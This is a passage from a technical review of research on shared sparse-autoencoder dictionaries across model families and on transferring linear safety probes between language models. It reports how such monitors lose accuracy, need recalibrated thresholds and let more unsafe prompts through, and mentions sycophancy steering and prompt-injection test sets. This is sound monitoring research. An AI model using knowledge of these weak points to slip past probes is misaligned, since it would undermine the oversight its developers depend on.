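A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, is an SAE whose dictionary can serve more than one model. Each latent has a separate direction in each model. For a matched pair of activations, the crosscoder computes one set of latents and uses it to reconstruct both:

*z* = σ(½(*U*_A*h*_A + *U*_B*h*_B) + *a*)
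*ĥ*_A = *D*_A*z* + *c*_A,  *ĥ*_B = *D*_B*z* + *c*_B

If a latent's direction is close to zero in one model, the latent belongs almost entirely to the other. Such latents are hard to find because training favours latents that reduce the reconstruction error in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of their 131,072 latents for each model and let both models share the other 90%. The reconstruction explained 81.7% of the variation in activations with or without the reserved latents.

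They found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among Qwen's reserved latents, and one for American exceptionalism among Llama's. Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already found that latents exclusive to one model tend to activate often and for several unrelated reasons.

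Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared latents with a steering vector that makes Llama flatter the user. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to this vector, then took a weighted average of the same latents' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made its replies flattering in much the same way. At least some directions therefore correspond between the two models, even though they differ in tokenizer, training data and design.

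### One dictionary for four models

A standard crosscoder needs activations from every model to compute its latents. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) developed a shared dictionary that can also run on one model at a time. They trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from different families and have different tokenizers. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at each position.

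Window matching can be extended to four models by closing a window only when all four have the same text. Of 4 million windows of English web text, 93% were a single token in every model. The positions kept make up 91.1% to 93.3% of each model's tokens. Matching failed in only nine of about 11,500 stretches of text. Seven were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where some tokenizers split a character between its bytes, so the fragments can't match anything until the character is complete. The other two involved 17-digit numbers, which exceed the limit of 16 tokens per window in models that give each digit its own token.

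Each model *m* has its own encoder, which computes a vector *a*ₘ with the strength of every latent. In about half of the training steps, the method adds these vectors, each divided by its length, and activates the 128 latents with the highest totals in all four models:

total = Σₘ *a*ₘ / ‖*a*ₘ‖

The division stops one model from dominating. Without it, Gemma, whose activations are by far the largest, contributed 93% of the total. In the other steps, one randomly chosen model determines which latents are active in all four models. This prepares the encoders for use on one model alone.

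The main part of the loss has two terms:

loss = average error within models + average error between models

The first term measures how well each model's latents reconstruct its own activation. The second measures how well they reconstruct the other models' activations, after rescaling to account for differences in size.

Ognev and colleagues compared the result with a separate SAE for each model. They matched each latent to the most strongly correlated latent in the other model's SAE. The table shows results with latents chosen separately for each model.

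| Measure | SharedSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 80.3% | 83.1% |
| Median correlation of a latent's strength between models | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Positions in common among a latent's 50 strongest (median) | 31.5 | 13.5 |

The shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variation as separate SAEs do, and its correlations are 1.8 times as high. On average, 59 of the 128 latents selected at a position are the same in all four models.

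### Does the training create the agreement?

Some of the agreement must come from training. At every training step, the method activates the same latents in every model, and the error between models is low only if those latents have similar strengths. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria for sharing, the choice of latents and their strengths. It doesn't directly optimise the third, whether a latent has the same meaning in each model.

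In an earlier, smaller version, they removed the error between models from the loss. The median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the overlap among the 50 strongest positions fell from 20 to 10. Reconstruction within each model barely changed. This part of the loss therefore explains some of the agreement. The remaining correlation could still come partly from the joint choice of latents, which they left in place.

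The comparison with separate SAEs also makes the models look more different than they are. When Ognev and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same Qwen model from different random starting weights, the correlation between matched latents was only 0.770. The correlation of 0.428 between models therefore reflects both SAE instability and differences between the models, and the factor of 1.8 is partly due to the unreliability of matching separate SAEs.

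Shuffling the latents reduced the correlation to about zero and the number of shared choices to about three of 128. This rules out chance as an explanation, but the training objective could still explain the original results.

An affine map provides a better test because it isn't trained to produce shared latents. Affine maps fitted on 1.7 million matched positions explained an average of 61.0% of the variation in one model's activations from another's, which shows that the four models' activations have a lot in common even without a shared dictionary. The shared dictionary explained 72.6% at a comparable stage of training, but its rescaling used the length of the target activation, which the affine map didn't have. In the smaller version, using one fixed scale per model instead lowered the dictionary's figure from 60.2% to 54.5%. A fair comparison would probably narrow the gap between the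 two methods without closing it.

Ognev and colleagues also trained dictionaries on three models, froze them, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The average correlation was again 0.785, although the fourth model had no influence on the dictionary. But its encoder did learn from the latents selected by the other three models. In a stricter test, they used an affine map to convert Gemma's activations into Qwen's and applied Qwen's encoder, which had never been trained on Gemma. The correlation with the other two models was still 0.722, so most of the correlation doesn't depend on training an encoder to match Gemma's latents to those of the other models.

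Two models may use a latent differently even if it activates similarly in both. Most scores for how well a label describes a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models, but the score for whether changing the latent has the effect its label predicts correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. This weaker correlation matters less for a monitor, which only has to detect a property, than for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

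### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The idea that different models form similar representations is older than these experiments. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version, arguing that as models grow, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but other researchers disagree about what is converging.

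Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Each model turns a set of *n* items into vectors, one per item. Write *N*_A(*i*) for the *k* items closest to item *i* in model A. The score is the average share of neighbours that two models have in common:

score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many other similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider activations allow more chance similarities, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They measured this effect by shuffling the pairing between items, and when they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still tended to have the same nearest neighbours across models, but not at the same distances.

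*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes both the scale and whether distances count, because the neighbour score ignores distances and most scores for overall structure use them. The paper adds a measure of overall structure that ignores distances, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Larger models also converged by this measure. The convergence weakened at both scales when distances also had to match.

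Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, few enough that an item's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of nearest neighbours with 1,024 items, but 0.8% with 15 million. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail. Agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the dataset grew, so this criticism applies less to pairs of language models.

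The debate has limited bearing on tokenizers, because these tests use one vector for each whole text or image. Matching neighbours also don't guarantee that an affine map will work. Suppose one model places four items at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but an affine map that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must send 3 to 3, not 10. Tests of maps and shared dictionaries on real activations are therefore better evidence of whether a probe could transfer.

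### What the matching leaves out

Window matching selects positions where a comparison is most likely to succeed. Most of the windows in SharedSAE's training are single tokens in all four models. In the remaining windows, the method drops every activation before the end of the window, which removes about 5% to 7% of the tokens in the matched text, depending on the model. At the dropped positions, one model has part of a word or number and another may have no activation. Ognev and colleagues found that agreement was similar for common and rare tokens, but they don't appear to have compared single-token windows with longer ones.

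Matching would drop a much larger share of positions if one of the models were byte-level. "Doctor doctro" is three tokens for GPT-4o and 13 for ByT5, so matching would keep only three of ByT5's 13 activations. The share would probably also be larger in languages that one tokenizer splits much more finely than the other, but SharedSAE's training text was English.

Both window-matching methods also skip whitespace and special tokens, including the markers that separate messages in a chat. Some of the safety probes described earlier read their activations at these markers. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps only to ordinary internet text and leave chat formatting to future work. A map that agrees well at matched positions therefore may not work at the positions a probe reads.

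The omission could matter when someone runs SharedSAE on a single model. No matching is needed then, so the encoder processes every token, including word fragments and chat markers it was never trained on. One could test whether it handles them by comparing its reconstruction error at these positions with its error at the positions that matching keeps.

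## Does a safety probe trained on one model family work on another?

A probe moved unchanged to a model from another family does no better than guessing. If researchers first translate between the two models' activation spaces, using a few hundred unlabelled texts, the probe usually keeps most of its ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is worse at predicting what the new model will do, and researchers must reset its alarm threshold. The main experiments date from October and November 2026. Most used activations from the end of a prompt, where differences between tokenizers probably matter least.

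### From a base model to its successors

A probe is easiest to move from a base model to a model trained further from it. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so the probe's weights fit without translation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the other was a "distilled" reasoning model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

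Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" He tested the probes only on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data. A model's safety direction runs from its average activation for safe prompts to its average for unsafe ones. The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

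| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC of the transferred probe | AUROC of the successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
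| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The transferred probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in performance. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. If the two kinds of prompt formed equal round clouds, a probe that was off by an angle θ would keep cos θ of the separation. That would be 82% to 86% for these models, with 82% corresponding to a rotation of 35°. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

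All three models in each family split the prompts into the same tokens, so these results isolate the effect of further training and don't cover a change of tokenizer.

Further training can also weaken probes more than this. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples, half of them refusals. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.08 to 0.10 in the 3B model and by 0.05 to 0.08 in the 7B model. They averaged their results over six layers, including early ones, and their probes read only the last token, whereas Tsatsos chose the best layer and averaged the last eight tokens. Either difference could explain why much less training had a larger effect.

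### Two ways to translate

An untranslated probe fails on a model from another family, even when it matches the size of that model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one runs on the other without changes. When Bakker and Louizos tried this, the average AUROC was 0.48 for probes for trivia questions and 0.50 for safety probes, where 0.5 is chance.

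Both common solutions compare the two models on anchor texts. In a relative representation, a list of angles replaces the activation. Write *h*(*x*) for the activation at the end of text *x*, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ for the anchors:

θᵢ(*x*) = arccos( *h*(*x*) · *h*(*a*ᵢ) / (‖*h*(*x*)‖ ‖*h*(*a*ᵢ)‖) )

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles in any model, whatever the width of the model's activations. Researchers train the probe on one model's angles and apply it to another's. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to decide which layers of the two models correspond.

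The other solution keeps the activations and rotates the probe. An orthogonal Procrustes map is the rotation *R* (reflections are also allowed) that brings one model's anchors as close as possible to the other's:

minimise Σᵢ ‖*Ra*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ‖²  subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the activations for anchor *i* in models A and B, minus each model's average. The singular value decomposition Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*a*ᵢᵀ = *USV*ᵀ gives the solution *R* = *UV*ᵀ. A probe with weights *w* on model A has weights *Rw* on model B. Unlike the affine maps that Chen and colleagues fitted, *R* can't stretch or shrink any direction.

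Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and model B's activations are model A's rotated by 90° and doubled in length. This example leaves out subtracting the averages.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for the message | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) |
| Activation for anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Activation for anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Angle to anchor 1 | 53.1° | 53.1° |
| Angle to anchor 2 | 36.9° | 36.9° |
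| Score with A's weights, (1, 1) | 7 | −2 |
| Score with rotated weights, (−1, 1) | – | 14 |

The unchanged probe gives a meaningless score on model B, even though the angles match exactly. The rotated probe gives 14 on model B, compared with 7 on model A. All its scores on model B are doubled in this way, so they rank messages in the same order, but a threshold chosen on model A would be wrong for model B.

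Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, so both methods lose something. Retention measures how much of a probe's advantage over guessing survives:

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

The native AUROC is the AUROC of a probe trained on the target model. If the transferred probe scores 0.970 and the native probe scores 0.976, retention is (0.970 − 0.5) / (0.976 − 0.5) = 98.7%. By this measure, the probes that Tsatsos moved to successor models had 92% to 98% retention.

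### Results with angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos tested relative representations on six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and on a separate group of four for maths. They drew 300 or 600 anchors from each task's training data. The trivia probes use the end of the prompt and predict which answer is correct. The safety probes use the model's whole reply and predict whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, will label it unsafe. The maths probes average over the first 128 tokens of a solution and predict whether the final answer will be right.

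| Task | Native AUROC | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source | Retention, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe replies (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe replies (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct solutions (MATH-500) | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

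Bakker and Louizos pick the source whose probe works best on the other source models, which requires no labels from the target. This method helps most on BeaverTails, where probes from Mistral-7B transfer badly.

The weak TruthfulQA result comes mostly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464 there, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. The model answers only 56% of these questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred better to models that answered more questions correctly (Spearman correlation 0.98). Perhaps the probes detect something like confidence in a well-known fact, which a model that doesn't know the fact would lack. Bakker and Louizos don't explain why the probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself still works.

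The probes had mixed results on three models from outside the original group. The trivia probes worked on all three. On Toxic-chat, AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails scores were lower still, but only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' replies were unsafe, or about two to ten in a test set of 200. The maths probes were close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524 compared with 0.787 for a native probe.

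AUROC again understates how much performance a working monitor would lose. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the native probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails replies and the transferred ones caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 53%.

### Results with a rotation

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted Procrustes rotations between six models: two from Qwen, two from Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model served as the source for the other five, giving 30 ordered pairs. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset unrelated to safety. The probes read the last token of the prompt, including the chat markers, 60% of the way through the layers.

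The researchers started with the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models and then added the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo. The AUROC figures below are for the first 12 pairs. Every probe's weights are the difference between the two classes' average activations.

| Task | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention, first 12 pairs | Retention, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
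| Unsafe or safe but alarming (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True or false statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Sycophancy | 0.781 | 0.707 | 74% | – |

Retention is high on the first three tasks, where the right answer depends only on the prompt. The TruthfulQA figure is inflated, because a different kind of probe does better on the target model. Measured against that probe, retention is 74%.

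The sycophancy probe predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. Models differ in when they do this, so a probe could transfer perfectly and still be wrong about the target model. To measure this effect separately, Alpman and Altun ran each source model's probe on the source model but scored it against the target model's behaviour. On prompts where the user contradicted both models' own answers, this lowered AUROC from 0.913 to 0.800, and moving the probe to the target model lowered it only slightly further, to 0.798. Nearly all of the loss on those prompts came from the models behaving differently. Across all 300 prompts, differences in behaviour accounted for about a third of the loss, and the probe's direction accounted for the rest.

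High retention also doesn't mean that transfer saves much work. On XSTest, a probe trained on four labelled examples from the target model did as well as the transferred one. Matching the transferred probe took about 20 examples on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on MATH-500. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available. Transfer is mainly useful if someone has deleted those texts or can't share them.

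The rotation did much better than relative representations when both used the same kind of probe. The typical average AUROC over the four prompt tasks was 0.878 with a rotation and 0.706 with angles. But both methods used the SQuAD anchors, while Bakker and Louizos had taken theirs from the task's own data. Angles to sentences from an encyclopedia may carry little information about how harmful a request is, so the comparison shows only which method works better with unrelated anchors.

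### Why simple probes transfer best

A difference-of-means probe takes the average activation for each class, μ₁ and μ₀, and uses the line between them as its weights. A discriminant probe also corrects for Σ, the scatter of examples within each class:

difference of means: *w* = μ₁ − μ₀  discriminant: *w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The correction gives more weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary little, because even a small difference between the classes is informative there. This usually improves the probe on the model it was trained on. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, makes a similar correction implicitly.

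Alpman and Altun found that high-variance directions match much better across models than low-variance ones. In a hypothetical example, a source model has one direction of each kind, and each class is normally distributed along both. Along the high-variance direction, the class means are 4 apart and the variance within each class is 16. Along the low-variance direction, the means are 0.5 apart and the variance is 0.25. In the target model, the low-variance direction has the same scatter but carries no information about the class.

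| Probe | Weights | AUROC on its own model | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant | 0.25 and 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 4 and 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The discriminant probe is better on its own model but relies on the direction that doesn't transfer. The results on TruthfulQA also show that tuning a probe on its own model can make it worse on others. When Alpman and Altun removed the last of the correction for scatter, native AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.873, while transferred AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.824. When they kept most of the correction, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 and lowered transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62.

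On XSTest, the transferred AUROC was 0.970 with difference of means and 0.911 with logistic regression. But the two methods were equal on hh-rlhf, and logistic regression transferred better in a test on unfamiliar prompt-injection attacks, which hide instructions in a text to hijack the model. The explanation is also incomplete. Alpman and Altun predicted that the advantage of difference of means would shrink with more training data, because noise in the low-variance directions would matter less. It didn't shrink on any of the four tasks, and it grew on XSTest.

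### Why a closer fit doesn't help

As expected, more flexible maps match the anchors better than a rotation does. The table shows results with 20,000 anchors, averaged over the four prompt tasks. The last column is the cosine similarity between the transferred probe's direction and that of the native difference-of-means probe.

| Map | Variation in new anchors explained | Transferred AUROC | Similarity to the native direction |
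|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one overall scale | 41% | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Ridge regression | 65% | 0.871 | 0.09 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 66% | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| Small neural network | 63% | 0.852 | 0.07 |

Ridge regression fits a linear map with a penalty on large weights. To keep its error on the anchors low, it shrinks the directions it can't predict reliably, which are mostly those that vary little in the anchors. It keeps about 88% of the size of the strongest quarter of directions and 12% of the weakest quarter. The strongest quarter contains 97% of the variation in SQuAD sentences, but about 40% of the MATH-500 probe and 20% of the TruthfulQA probe lie outside it. Ridge regression shrinks these parts of the probes because SQuAD sentences vary little along them, while a rotation preserves their lengths.

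This is consistent with the advice to avoid low-variance directions, because the two explanations refer to different texts. A direction that distinguishes hard maths problems from easy ones may vary a lot among maths problems and hardly at all among sentences from an encyclopedia.

The choice of anchors can matter more than their number. Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten other languages. With 600 mixed anchors, AUROC on the unfamiliar prompt-injection attacks rose from 0.781 to 0.887, while 5,000 SQuAD sentences gave 0.849. The mix made almost no difference on the four prompt tasks.

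### Setting the threshold again

Alpman and Altun set thresholds that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied them to XSTest. The transferred probes raised false alarms on 31% of XSTest's safe prompts and the native probes on 27%, so most of the increase comes from the change of prompts rather than the change of model. XSTest's safe prompts are designed to look unsafe, so a threshold set on ordinary prompts is too low for them.

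The researchers set the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts (125) and tested it on the other half. Across random splits, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.0%, but it was above 10% in one of every 20 splits. The table shows how many unsafe prompts each probe caught.

| Probe | Native | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Logistic regression | 80.5% | 50.7% |

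The share of unsafe prompts that got through rose from 14.0% to 18.9% with difference of means, even though its retention is above 96%, and from 19.5% to 49.3% with logistic regression.

Tsatsos found that a threshold can also fail on new prompts without a change of family. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another dataset, OR-Bench, on the same base models. Changing the model can also increase false positives. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although AUROC barely changed. The probes may also be detecting alarming language more than harm. On OR-Bench, the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.669, only slightly better than a classifier that used just the letters in the prompt, which had 0.640.

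### Does sharing a tokenizer matter?

None of these experiments changes the tokenizer alone. Both research groups also take one activation per anchor from the end of the text, when both models have processed all of it. They therefore don't need window matching to pair up tokens, and a difference in how the models split a word can affect the probe only if it still affects the activation at the end of the prompt.

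Some pairs of models share a tokenizer, which allows a rough comparison. Among Bakker and Louizos's six models, the three Qwen models split ordinary text the same way, and so do the two Llama models. Mistral has its own tokenizer. The researchers compared the average AUROC of transferred safety probes within and between groups of models.

| Grouping | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
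| Exact family, such as Qwen2.5 | 0.849 | 0.808 |
| Llama and Mistral in one group, Qwen in the other | 0.812 | 0.815 |

Probes transfer slightly better within exact families, but models in a family share training data and design as well as a tokenizer. The broader grouping is a more useful comparison. Eight of the 12 ordered pairs within a group share a tokenizer and none of the 18 pairs between groups do, yet the averages are almost equal. Each model has two partners in its own group and three in the other, so an unusually good or bad model has the same weight in both averages. Such models affect transfer much more than the grouping does. Mistral-7B's probes had an average AUROC of 0.664 on the other models, while probes from each of the other models averaged above 0.82.

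Individual results also suggest that a shared tokenizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a probe to transfer. Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA probe was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, which has the same tokenizer. In another same-tokenizer test, a general-knowledge probe from an 8B Llama model scored 0.512 on a 1B one, though a probe trained on the 1B model itself reached only 0.682. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a version of Chen and colleagues' paper on affine maps, reports that probes moved from the smallest Pythia model to a larger one failed on code and language datasets, even though the two models share a tokenizer and training data. By contrast, retention on XSTest was 96.5% for Alpman and Altun's 18 additional pairs, all of which cross model families.

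Their appendix compares individual pairs of models but gives no AUROC for them. For the first 12 pairs, it lists the correlation between a direction's variance and how well that direction matches across the two models. On XSTest, the correlation is highest for the two Gemma models, at 0.545, followed by 0.544 from Qwen3.5-9B to the smaller Gemma. These figures don't suggest that pairs within a family form a separate group.

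Bakker and Louizos found that models within a family arrange texts more similarly than models from different families do. They tried to match 600 unlabeled anchors between two models using the distances alone. On Toxic-chat, they matched 46.8% correctly within a family and 5.3% between families, compared with 0.16% by chance. But when the anchors' identities were known, probes transferred about equally well within families (AUROC 0.823) and between them (0.846). On BeaverTails, probes transferred better within families (0.875) than between them (0.784).

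The tests also used mostly ordinary English, which subword tokenizers split in similar ways. The main exception is a set of Turkish prompt-injection attacks. Alpman and Altun's probes, trained on English, had an AUROC of 0.98 on these attacks without transfer and 0.96 after it, so changing models reduced performance only slightly, even in a language that many tokenizers split into smaller pieces. Alpman and Altun don't report tests with typing errors or non-canonical splits, which could affect two models differently.

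Mishra and colleagues found that the activation at the last chat marker, at the end of the prompt, partly reflects whether the model will refuse. Alpman and Altun read their probes there, so some of the agreement between models could come from similar refusal training rather than similar representations of harm. Tsatsos used raw text without chat markers, but only compared models within the same family.

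### Probes that read every token

A monitor that runs while a model writes needs a score at every token, not just at the end of a prompt. The closest published test is Bakker and Louizos's safety task, which calculates the angles to the anchors at each token of the reply and then averages them. Because the probe is linear, scoring this average gives the same result as averaging the probe's scores at the individual tokens. The AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.816 in the table above therefore show that per-token scores carry some information across families when averaged over a whole reply.

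The averaged results don't show whether the score at any single token is reliable, because averaging can hide errors at word fragments. Each model also writes its own replies, so the text differs between models and the lower retention on this task can't be attributed to the tokens.

Bakker and Louizos also tried an attention probe, which did worse than plain averaging, both on the model it was trained on and after transfer. On ordinary activations from a single model, attention did about as well as averaging, so the problem seems to come from combining attention with angles. No one appears to have tested a transferred probe that flags individual tokens or takes the highest score in a text.
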